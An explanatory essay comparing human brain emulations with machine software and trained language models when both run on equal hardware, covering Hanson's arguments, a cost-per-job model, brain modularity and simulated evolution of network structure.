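# Brain emulations against machine intelligence on equal hardware

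## What is being compared when brains and machines run on the same hardware?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. No one has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. If the technique ever worked on people, it would produce a mind with a particular person's skills, which anyone holding the file could copy. This mind would run on the same chips as ordinary programs and AI systems, so an employer could compare how cheaply each does a given job. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who calls such minds "ems", has argued that it is less obvious than most people suppose which would be cheaper.

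### What an emulation is

Building an emulation would take three steps. First, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, and trace which nerve cells connect to which. Next, researchers model how the cells behave and change. The wiring map doesn't show how strongly one cell drives another, so they have to work this out from recordings of living brains or from molecules visible in the tissue. They also need rules for how connections strengthen and weaken, without which the emulation could not learn a new job. Last, they run the model, feeding it sights and sounds and turning its output into speech or movement. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work slightly differently. They make recording live brain activity a separate stage because researchers use the recordings both to set the model's parameters and, later, to check whether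 the finished model behaves correctly.

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. They call it an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions well but would not be an emulation of the writer. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

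An AI system that borrows loosely from the brain is not a brain emulation. Artificial neural networks consist of simple connected units and are named for the units' resemblance to nerve cells. But a typical network has only one kind of unit, while a brain has many kinds of nerve cell. Its connections are not copied from a real brain, and nothing in it corresponds to the timing of nerve impulses. These features belong at the "pure simulation" end of the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues drew up.

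Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. Researchers do not know whether a faithful model needs only neurons and their connections, or also the supporting glial cells, hormones or individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. An emulation competing for jobs has to meet a narrower standard than one meant to let a person survive death. It has to keep the person's skill, judgement and ability to learn, but not necessarily everything a relative would recognise.

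### Hanson's question

Hanson compares minds with programs by treating both as code. Brain code is the organisation of a brain, both what evolved and what was learned over a lifetime, regarded as software. A living person runs brain code on the hardware where it arose, and an emulation runs it on chips. Machine software is either written or trained. People or other programs compose written software line by line, as with a spreadsheet or a payroll system. In a trained network, such as a large language model, programmers write the training procedure, but the behaviour comes from numbers (weights) that the procedure fits to data.

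Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which emulations arrive before any comparably disruptive form of AI. In *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2016) described this future as a world where emulations of scanned people do most cognitive and much physical labour, and he agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that it would not come about. Hanson kept to the scenario in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans, and that they would run much faster than people do and work long hours for subsistence wages.

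Two blog posts discuss the rivalry with machine software. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (August 2017), Hanson observes that human software is stuck in human brains. Artificial hardware has improved far faster than brains have, so part of what looks like the progress of machines against people is the progress of chips. Once someone finds a way to move brain code onto those chips, emulations will also benefit from every hardware improvement, and the remaining question will be which software is more productive at which task. Hanson considers emulation the most direct way to move the code, but he allows that people may find others.

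The second post, Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, dates from about 2018 or later, since he refers in it to *The Age of Em* as his first book and his second came out in January 2018. He describes a choice that designers face. Someone who needs a system controlled can use either kind of code, and under competition will choose whichever is more cost-effective for that system. Across the whole economy, these choices may determine what share of resources goes to running human-like minds. Hanson had looked for earlier analyses of the question and found few. Some people told him it was obvious that brain code could not compete anywhere, but they rarely explained why.

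The long record of machines taking over human tasks cannot by itself show whether brains or machines have the better software, because the machines also had better hardware in every case. Finding out would require holding the hardware fixed, which nobody can do yet.

Hanson's framing is partly dated because most of his argument concerns code that people type. In 2017 he compared brain code with the software "that we write (or train)", and the later post mentions statistical learning from large datasets in a single sentence, as the source of a few parts of artificial code. Large language models are trained, so they need not share the weaknesses of typed programs. They also do not fit easily into the three possible origins of human-level AI that Hanson listed in a grant proposal: emulations, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, or a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds.

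### Three meanings of "equal hardware"

"The same hardware" can mean that both kinds of code have access to the same chips at the same price per chip. The whole comparison assumes this hardware parity. Hanson expects "near equal access to artificial hardware" once brain code can move. Equal access doesn't mean that the chips suit both kinds of code equally well. An emulation could rent any chip on the market and still be running on one designed for other software. Hanson points out that people have spent decades matching familiar software to familiar hardware, while human software has the advantage of fitting language, firms, law and government.

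"The same hardware" can also mean equal spending. Each side gets a thousand dollars' worth of computing, and the comparison counts the jobs each one finishes. This tests competitiveness, because an employer cares about cost and results. One side can use ten times as many chips per attempt and still win if it succeeds often enough to make up for the extra cost.

Equal hardware can also mean an equal number of operations, usually counted in FLOP/s, the arithmetic operations on fractional numbers that a computer performs each second. This comparison is relevant to how efficient the brain's methods are, but it is a poor guide to cost. Two programs with the same operation count can cost quite different amounts to run, because chips also need memory and have to pass data to one another. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, are now the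 main hardware limits on models of mammal brains. They estimate that one top-end chip can supply enough arithmetic for a model of a mouse brain, but that holding the model in memory takes several.

### The cost of a finished job

Equal spending leads to a simple rule for choosing between two kinds of code:

**cost per finished job = (hourly hardware cost × hours) ÷ chance of success + development cost ÷ number of uses**

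The first term is the resources used to run the code per finished job. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the user tries again after every failure, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so code that works one time in four needs an average of four attempts per finished job. The second term is the resources used to create the code, divided by the number of jobs it ever finishes.

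Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm needs a certain kind of technical report a million times.

| | Machine software | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per hour | $2 | $6 |
| Hours per attempt | 1 | 2 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $12 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 80% |
| Running cost per finished job | $20 | $15 |
| Development cost | $1 million | $3 million |
| Development cost per job, over a million jobs | $1 | $3 |
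| Total per finished job | $21 | $18 |

The machine software costs a sixth as much per attempt as the emulation but more overall, because nine in ten attempts fail. This result is fragile, though. With only 100,000 reports to write, development makes up more of the cost and the machine software is cheaper, at $30 against $45. The two break even at 400,000 reports. Over the full million, the machine software would match the emulation's cost if its success rate rose from 10% to about 12%, because a small gain in reliability saves a lot of money when most attempts fail.

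The rule assumes that someone notices each failure and has the work done again, which isn't true of many jobs. Failures in a computer program are easy to notice if it has a good set of tests. Noticing a bad legal opinion or hiring decision may take an expert, whose fee the firm should add to the cost of every attempt, or it may take years, by which time the damage is done. The rule also assumes that retrying helps. If the software handles half of the reports perfectly and can never handle the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but no number of attempts will finish the second half. Using the average success rate then makes unreliable software look cheaper than it is.

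The closest match to this rule in the emulation literature is a condition that Jacob Cannell, of the computing company Vast.ai, proposed at the 2023 workshop. According to Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, emulation is economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of artificial general intelligence, meaning machine software that can do the whole range of human mental work. He divided the cost of an emulation into scanning, imaging and running, and compared the imaging cost with the cost of training an AI system. Under the rule above, scanning, imaging and training are all development costs. Cannell's condition is stricter than necessary if jobs differ. An emulation that costs more than AI on most work could still be economically viable for the jobs where AI keeps failing, provided there are enough of them to pay for the scan.

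### Living people as evidence

No human emulation exists to test, but for part of the rule, living people are a good substitute. An accurate emulation of an accountant works by the same internal causes as the accountant, so it should make the same judgements and mistakes. How often a person succeeds at a task, and after how many hours of thought, is therefore direct evidence of how their emulation would do. This makes any trial that compares people with AI systems on the same work relevant. The comparison should use the best available person, because employers who can copy any worker who agrees to a scan have little reason to copy an average one. Hanson expects this too, according to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk.

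How well an emulation can substitute for a person depends on how accurately it reproduces that person's brain. An emulation of an accountant that misses some subtle feature of the brain might pass for the accountant in conversation but lose track of a long audit.

Living people provide no information about what an emulation would cost to run. A brain computes through the physics of its own cells for the price of food, but a computer has to calculate what those cells would do, and the cost depends on how much detail the calculation needs. Observing a person at work can't reveal that. Wages don't reveal the running cost either. Hanson cites the fact that human brains still earn the vast majority of wages as a sign of how powerful their code is, and this is some evidence of quality. But a wage also reflects how few people can do a job and what they could earn elsewhere. Once employers could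 copy a skilled worker at will, that scarcity would disappear and pay would fall towards the cost of the hardware, which isn't part of today's wages.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The comparison assumes that emulation works at least well enough to preserve a person's ability to do a job. It also assumes that emulations and machine software are available at the same time. That may not happen even if emulation is possible, because machine software might take over most work long before anyone scans a human brain.

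It also assumes that competition is allowed. A government could forbid the copying of people, or grant emulations rights to rest and pay that raise their price far above the cost of the chips. It could just as easily reserve certain jobs for human minds and exclude machine software. In any of these cases, cost per job would no longer decide who does the work. Hanson accepts that non-competitive futures are possible but thinks them "harder to arrange than many imagine". He does not defend that claim there. People may also want emulations for reasons unrelated to work. According to the Foresight Institute, Cannell named continuing one's own life as one of the two main motives for the technology. Someone who pays for a scan in the hope of outliving their body will not much mind if a cheaper program can do an emulation's job.

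## How does brain code differ from written software and trained networks?

How code works affects how often it succeeds at a job and the resources it needs to run. Hanson therefore began by listing structural differences between brains and programs, most of them distinctions that engineers make and evolution did not. His fullest list is in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and a blunter one is in another post there, *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*. Trained networks, which he mostly left aside, resemble brains in some ways and hand-written programs in others.

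### Brains and written programs

A payroll program can run on an old laptop or a new one because it is a file, separate from the machine that executes it. A person's knowledge of French consists of the strengths of particular connections between particular nerve cells, and nobody can move it to another brain. Hanson describes this as a failure to separate hardware from software. Emulation would separate them, but only by copying the entire brain, and the copy would contain the French without isolating it.

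The payroll program also does its job without changing, and it improves only when a programmer edits it. A doctor changes a little with every patient. She learns and works using the same brain circuits, so she gets better on the job without anyone retraining her, and she can pick up bad habits the same way.

Brains also mix memory with processing. In an ordinary computer, an employee's salary sits in a memory chip until the processor fetches it, works out the tax and writes back the result. A brain uses the same connections to store what a friend looks like and to recognise the friend.

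A computer finds a stored item by its address, a number that gives the item's location but not its contents, whereas people find memories by their contents. The first notes of a song bring back the rest, and the smell of floor polish can bring back a school corridor. People can therefore recall something easily from a fragment, but they find it hard to search everything they remember. A program can list every employee whose name begins with K, while few people could list everyone they have met whose name does. Programs can imitate recall by content, as search engines do, but someone has to build an index on top of the addresses.

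Most nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor performs billions of steps a second. The brain makes up for this slowness by having many cells work at once. Hanson gives the example of a person recognising the sight and sound of a predator simultaneously. A traditional program, by contrast, does one step after another. But parallelism helps the brain less with deliberate thought. Someone multiplying 37 by 24 in their head goes step by step, and Hanson thinks the versatile work that will matter most in future is mostly of this kind.

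Experiments support his claim about the steps. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe conscious thought as a bottleneck that handles one item at a time. Attending to one thing can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds or prevent it altogether, as when people absorbed in a task fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

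Brains tolerate local damage much better than written programs do. Deleting one character can stop a program from running. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, examined a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. He kept his language, could walk with a cane, and after three years returned to part-time work as a graphic designer. Six years after the stroke, most of his test results were in the low normal range. But he had lost the left half of his field of vision and some strength on his left side, and he scored 8 out of 20 on a test of recognising incomplete pictures, where healthy people average 13.

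Cases like this make brains look tougher than they are, because doctors are more likely to publish remarkable recoveries. Fisher and colleagues note that outcomes after the emergency surgery he had vary widely. The right hemisphere also has a rough counterpart on the left, but the brainstem has no backup, and a far smaller injury there can kill.

Hanson's account of deliberate thought needs correcting. He writes that at each step the whole brain works in parallel, adding up many small contributions. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, scanned people who solved a maze by moving their eyes from junction to junction. At each junction they chose between two open moves, and in a control condition they followed the only open one. Subtracting the control activity from the maze activity left a specific, scattered set of regions that closely matched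 the "multiple-demand" system, a group of areas that become more active in many kinds of hard task. Earlier researchers, quoted in *On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent network*, had likewise found that much of the frontal cortex hardly responds to such demands. Subtraction can't prove that the other regions were idle, since anything equally active in both conditions cancels out. But these results don't support the idea that every region contributes to every choice.

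A weaker version of Hanson's claim still holds, and it is the one that matters for cost. In the Overcoming Bias post, he says a big disadvantage of brains is that even a very simple task takes up an entire one. A clerk checking forms for missing signatures can't free up the parts of her brain that recognise music for other work, while a signature-checking program has no such parts. An emulation of the clerk would have to run those parts too, unless someone worked out which ones it could do without.

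### Four meanings of "modular"

Hanson says brains seem "less modular than artificial code". Many neuroscientists call the brain modular, but they and Hanson mostly mean different things by the word. It can mean that the brain has specialised regions, that its connections form clusters, that some mental faculties are isolated from the rest, or that someone could change one part without disturbing the others.

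The brain has specialised regions. Some areas of the cortex respond selectively to faces, others to places, speech or music. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes separate brain networks for language, reasoning about other minds, reasoning about physical objects, and formal reasoning such as mathematics. Researchers locate the language network by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of non-words. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), this network responds to both speech and writing and works similarly across languages, although this account is somewhat controversial. Hanson accepts that the brain has identifiable parts.

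The formal-reasoning network is the multiple-demand system, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used scans of 449 people to find ten areas in each hemisphere that responded to all three of the mental demands they compared. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes another 17 regions that respond in this way, but more weakly. A brain can therefore have specialised regions and still use the same ones for many different jobs.

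Whether the brain's connections form clusters is a separate question, because regions that work together may lie far apart. Network scientists treat the brain as a graph, with regions as points and connections as lines, and measure its modularity with a score:

**Q = share of connections that fall inside clusters − share expected by chance**

The chance figure depends on how many connections each point has. If a network has two equal clusters, about half the connections would fall inside them by chance. If 80% do, Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

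Much of the human evidence on clusters comes from activity rather than wiring. Researchers count two regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together while a person rests. Fisher and colleagues used an existing atlas that groups 400 regions of the cortex into seven networks on this basis. The ten core multiple-demand areas are also strongly connected to one another in this sense, although they are spread widely over the cortex. Brain size may be one cause of clustering. *The relationship between interhemispheric homotopic functional connectivity and left-right difference* cites a proposal that in large brains, high-speed processes must stay within one hemisphere.

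The networks remain connected to one another, and the links between them can strengthen. In the man who had lost a hemisphere, connections between networks were on average about two standard deviations stronger than in 20 healthy people. Fisher and colleagues also summarise a 2019 study of six adults who had lost a hemisphere to surgery in childhood. Their networks were generally intact internally but unusually strongly connected to each other. The man's case is weaker evidence of change, because nobody had scanned him before the stroke and most of the comparison group was younger.

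None of this shows whether brains are more or less clustered than programs, because a region of cortex and a function in a program are too different for comparing Q scores to mean much.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined modularity more strictly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a faculty modular if it works from its own limited information and the rest of the mind can't interfere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them, so the viewer's knowledge doesn't reach the part of vision that judges length.

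In Dehaene and Naccache's account, vision, language and the control of movement each depend on fast circuits that are largely closed to one another. Conscious thought relies on a "global workspace", a widely connected network that takes up one piece of information at a time and makes it available to all of these circuits. If someone notices a briefly flashed image, activity spreads suddenly across much of the cortex about a quarter of a second later; otherwise it stays within the specialised circuits and quickly dies away. Some visual illusions also change what people report seeing without necessarily changing how they reach for the object.

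Fodor himself thought that general reasoning was not modular, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. The multiple-demand areas fit this view because, as Mione and colleagues note, they carry information about what a person sees, the rules of the task and the response to make. The evidence so far suggests sealed-off faculties for perception and movement but not for deliberate thought. However, Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, and not all researchers accept it.

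When Hanson discusses modularity as a principle, he means it in the engineering sense of a design in which changing one part forces few changes elsewhere. A programmer can replace the tax table in a payroll program without touching the part that prints payslips, or reuse the table in another program. Nobody can do this with a brain, for example by replacing one person's poor arithmetic with another person's better arithmetic. Altering the multiple-demand areas to improve arithmetic would risk altering planning as well.

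People who manage with one hemisphere don't clearly show that brains are modular in this sense. Removing a well-separated module takes away one function and leaves everything else as it was. The man did lose vision and movement on his left side in this way, but the remaining half of his brain seems to have reorganised itself to make up for the loss.

Duplication, which is different from modularity, also helps brains survive damage. Each hemisphere apparently has its own version of much of the whole brain. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes two children whose right hemisphere had been completely disconnected by surgeons. Both functioned typically in daily life, and even the disconnected hemisphere kept its network organisation. *Default-mode network activity is retained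 in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an isolated hemisphere also retains activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that are active at rest.

Hanson's description of brain code as "less modular" is right in the engineering sense, and in Fodor's sense it is right for general reasoning. It would be wrong if it meant that the brain lacks specialised regions or clusters. Even the engineering claim partly reflects the limits of today's tools. Surgeons can't edit single connections, so the brain may be easier to take apart than it looks. An emulation would allow a fairer test, because its owner could alter any connection and see what else changed.

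### Where trained networks fall

Adding trained networks gives three kinds of code to compare. The last four rows of the table are the four meanings of "modular".

| | Written software | Trained network | Living brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can move to other hardware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learns while it works | Rarely | Usually not | Yes |
| Memory and processing | Separate | Separate on the chip, mixed in the weights | Mixed |
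| Finds stored items by | Address | Mostly content | Content |
| Order of work | Mostly sequential, fast | Parallel within a layer, sequential across layers and words | Parallel and slow; deliberate thought sequential |
| Effect of small local damage | Often fatal | Usually mild, but severe in some places | Usually partial loss, but severe in some places |
| Needed for a simple step | Only the relevant code | The whole network, or selected parts | A whole brain |
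| Specialised parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clustered connections | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Sealed-off faculties | Where programmers build them | Not shown | In perception and movement, probably |
| Parts that can be changed alone | Many | Few | Few |

A company can copy a language model's weights to as many chips as it can afford, and every copy will have the same abilities. Training usually ends before customers start using the model. The model can use what a customer wrote earlier in a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the effect ends with the conversation. Dehaene and Naccache count the lack of a lasting memory for events among the main differences between people and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Some products save notes and feed them back into the model later, but this resembles consulting a written record more than learning a skill.

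Trained networks hold knowledge much as brains do. A language model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France in weights that also do the processing and help store many other facts, rather than in a table of capital cities. It finds relevant earlier text mainly by content, using a mechanism called attention that compares the current word with previous ones. The resemblance to brains is in the code and not in the hardware, because the chip still keeps its memory apart from its processors and finds each weight by its address.

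Hanson's contrast between slow parallel brains and fast sequential programs fits language models poorly. A chip multiplies thousands of numbers at once within a layer, but the layers run in order, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a single pass through the layers for each. In a brain, activity circulates and keeps itself going without new input. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but they allow that a model's many layers, and the text it produces and then takes back as input, may partly serve the same function.

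#### Specialised units

Specialised parts can develop in a trained network without anyone designing them. Han and colleagues tested six language models on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each artificial neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed to the difference, and kept the top 0.1%. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

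Interfering with the neurons confirmed the result. Replacing the activity of one task's top neurons with activity from the altered version of its problems lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, but by only 2.5% in other domains. Disrupting the language neurons produced grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact. In GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

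The specialised neurons for different domains mostly lie side by side in the same middle and late layers, so they don't form separate anatomical regions. An overlap of 12.9% also means that two tasks in the same domain usually share only a small part of their top neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that brains and language models may divide up their work in the same way because this division is a general principle of intelligent systems. But the models learned from text that people wrote, which may already contain traces of how human brains divide up their work.

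Trained networks tolerate some damage, which fits the idea that much of their knowledge is spread out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic disabled random sets of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each set contained 1% of the heads in a broad middle band of layers, and disabling it changed the model's most likely next token at only 2% of positions. Han and colleagues found much larger effects because they deliberately chose the most important neurons.

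#### Networks with built-in parts

Some engineers divide trained networks into parts. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If each expert handled one subject, an owner might be able to improve the legal expert without affecting the medical one.

Researchers disagree about how far experts specialise. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some argue that experts cover broad subjects such as coding or biology, and others that they mostly handle surface features such as syntax. The paper itself finds experts with narrow functions. One handles patent and legal citations, and some others raise the odds of likely continuations after words such as "and" or "but". *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) instead describes a "standing committee" of experts that processes text from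 every domain.

*RouterInterp* (2026) tested whether experts specialise in broad subjects by tracing text from different sources, including GitHub and scientific papers, through a recent model. If experts specialised by source, a few would receive text from a given source at many times the average rate, and most would receive almost none. But for most pairs of expert and source, the rate was at or below the source's share of all the text. *RouterInterp* considers the possibility that each expert covers a mix of very small, unrelated topics.

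The way neurons are distributed among experts explains part of the disagreement. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one domain. In one of its settings, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons specific to a domain. The router selected these experts more often for that domain, but they also served other domains. So neurons do specialise, but their specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries that engineers drew between experts. Replacing the "legal" expert would probably disturb other subjects too, which is why the table lists trained networks as having few parts that can be changed alone.

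#### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also found something in language models that resembles the brain's global workspace. They measured how a small change in the model's internal activity at each layer would affect the words it might produce then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This let them pick out the concepts the model was ready to put into words, even if it never did. They call this set of concepts the J-space.

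The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but complex reasoning depends on it. When the J-space was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with multi-step reasoning. In another experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French" while a model was reading a Spanish text. When questioned, the model said the text was in French and named the franc as the old currency, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

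This looks like the brain's division between deliberate thought and automatic processing. The workspace is also small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. Circuits throughout the network read from and write to the J-space, so changing its contents would affect many abilities at once.

The resemblance does not extend to Fodor's modules. Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of sealed-off modules with specific functions. Dehaene and Naccache add that the J-space uses the same units as automatic processing, whereas their theory predicts that the brain has specialised workspace cells with long connections. The method is also approximate, since it finds only concepts that a single token can express.

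### Two kinds of code or three

Hanson's division of software into brain code and artificial code no longer works for predicting which jobs each will do, because it groups trained networks with modular software. He expects artificial code to do well at small, separable tasks because it is modular, and brains to do well at tasks that involve many others because brains are integrated. This reasoning still applies to a payroll program, but not to a language model, which, like a brain, is not modular in the engineering sense. If a language model does worse than brains at tasks that involve many others, the cause must be something else, such as its failure to learn on the job.

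Two questions distinguish these kinds of code better than Hanson's one: whether someone can change parts of the code separately, and whether its owner can copy it. The answer to both is mostly yes for written software and no for a living brain, while a trained network is easy to copy but hard to change in parts. Many current products combine trained networks with written software, as when a language model calls a calculator.

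Like a trained network, an emulation would still have code too tangled for anyone to edit easily, but its owner could copy it as often as the hardware allowed. On both counts, the closest competitor of an emulated accountant is a language model rather than the accounting software that Hanson's contrast suggests. An emulation would differ from today's language models mainly in learning while it works and staying active without new input.

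## Did scarcity make brain code better organised and slower to decay?

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson traces most of the differences between brains and programs to a shortage of space. He argues that evolution had so little room for new brain code that it had to keep improving the organisation of the old, and that well-organised code decays more slowly. If he is right, an emulation would give computers better-organised code than programmers usually have time to write. Parts of the argument fit the evidence, but simulations contradict one step, and the claim about decay is hard to test on a brain.

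### From scarce tissue to tangled code

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. A programmer who runs out of memory can buy more, and can keep programs on a disk until someone needs them. But brains don't separate software from hardware, so any limit on brain tissue also limited the software.

Hanson concludes that a brain could gain a new ability only by growing, by losing an old ability to make room, or by doing its existing work in less space. He thinks the third way was especially important, and it favours abstraction, which means replacing many similar special-purpose parts with fewer general ones. If an animal has to judge distance when it jumps, reaches and strikes, one circuit that serves all three movements takes less tissue than three circuits. But sharing a circuit makes the movements depend on each other, so a mutation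 that improves the strike may spoil the jump. Hanson therefore concludes that brain code is "better integrated and abstracted, but less modular" than artificial code.

Programmers have plenty of empty memory. In Hanson's description, they look for existing code that nearly does the job, and if they find none, they write new code from scratch. They limit the links between new code and old, because people can predict what code will do only when it comes in fairly separate pieces. They also put limited effort into the overall design, since the program will probably not last long enough to justify a better one. As they adapt the program to new needs, it rots, meaning each change makes the next useful change harder. Programmers can delay this by refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, but they often end up writing a new program.

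Hanson's general principles don't quite lead to this result. He also writes that better abstractions improve organisation, and that better organisation makes modularity more effective. By that reasoning, a long search for good organisation should have left brains more modular. To conclude the opposite, he has to assume that the space saved by sharing parts mattered more than the freedom to change them separately. Scarcity also fits badly with redundancy, which Hanson suggests as one reason brains survive damage. If tissue was too scarce to duplicate, it is odd that some people manage well with one hemisphere.

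Brains could also grow. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume over about the last three million years. The general abilities that make people valuable workers seem to have developed while space was increasing, although the larger brains needed more energy and may still have been short of space.

### Simulated evolution

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of brains with tissue that needs fewer resources, but they can evolve small artificial networks under different conditions and compare the results. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used networks of up to 23 units, eight of which were the pixels of a simple eye. Certain patterns in the left four pixels counted as an object, as did slightly different patterns in the right four. The networks had to detect whether both sides contained an object. A modular solution would check each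 side separately and then combine the two answers.

Each run started with random networks and kept a population of 1,000. In every generation, the fitter networks left more copies, with random changes to their connections. In one set of 50 runs, fitness depended only on the share of correct answers. In another 50, selection also favoured shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time, to reflect that performance matters more in nature. After 25,000 generations, Clune and colleagues used the score Q to measure how strongly the connections clustered. In further runs, they switched networks that performed perfectly to a related task, detecting an object on either side, and counted the generations needed to adapt. They also tested the reverse switch.

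| | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" (median) | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

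Scarce wiring made these networks more modular, the opposite of what Hanson's account would suggest. The networks also adapted much faster, as one would expect if mutations could change one part without disturbing the others. When Clune and colleagues gave the networks a task that needed information from every pixel at once, penalising connections still increased modularity, but by less.

The results favour Hanson on another point, because scarcity did improve the networks' organisation. Networks with costly connections had fewer units and fewer connections, and they performed better. Clune and colleagues suggest that this was because there was less to get right. They also found many tangled networks that solved the problem perfectly, so selection for performance alone did not favour tidier ones. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that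 a cost on connections also led to hierarchy, which helped the networks adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

Changing goals can have a similar effect without any scarcity. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits and small neural networks while repeatedly switching the task. The tasks shared the same sub-problems but combined them differently, for example by requiring a condition to hold on "both sides" in one task and on "either side" in another. The networks evolved a module for each sub-problem, so after a switch evolution only had to rewire the links between modules. When the task stayed the same, the networks became tangled. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) says that under an unchanging task, even a network that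 starts out modular soon picks up connections that raise its fitness and blur its modules.

It is less clear how often changing goals have this effect in nature. Parter, Kashtan and Alon found that bacteria from more changeable environments had more modular metabolic networks, but a later paper, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, reopened the question. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulation in which hosts and parasites kept changing each other's goals. Modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half of the genes took part. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes a cause that does not require changing goals. In its simulations, modules arose when a network of genes had to produce new patterns of activity while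 keeping its old ones. A brain that gains an ability without losing its existing ones is in a similar position.

These simulations show that scarcity doesn't always reduce modularity, but they don't refute all of Hanson's argument. Clune and colleagues penalised connections but not units, whereas Hanson's argument concerns the total amount of tissue. Objects also looked different on the two sides, so a network had little to gain from using one detector for both. A fairer test would penalise units and set dozens of tasks with steps in common. In real brains, cells as well as wiring use up limited resources. This might explain why brains have densely connected clusters as well as areas that serve many kinds of task, such as the multiple-demand system.

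### The size of the genome

Evolution also had to fit its instructions for building a brain into the genome, and this limit was tighter than the size of the skull. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and something like 100 trillion connections. Picking out one cell among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need:

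**100 trillion connections × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits**

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this constraint the "genomic bottleneck" and argued that the genome must contain rules for wiring rather than a wiring diagram. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" takes up the same space whether it applies to ten cells or ten million. The roundworm *C. elegans* could do without such rules, because it has only 302 nerve cells and several thousand connections, and a full list of them would fit easily into its genome of 100 million letters.

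The genome limit therefore supports Hanson's claim about abstraction, though for a different reason from the one he gives. Large brains would have had to grow from compact, general rules even if tissue had not been scarce. But this applies only to what evolution specified. A person's knowledge of tax law isn't encoded in the genome, so it could be as sprawling as the tissue allows.

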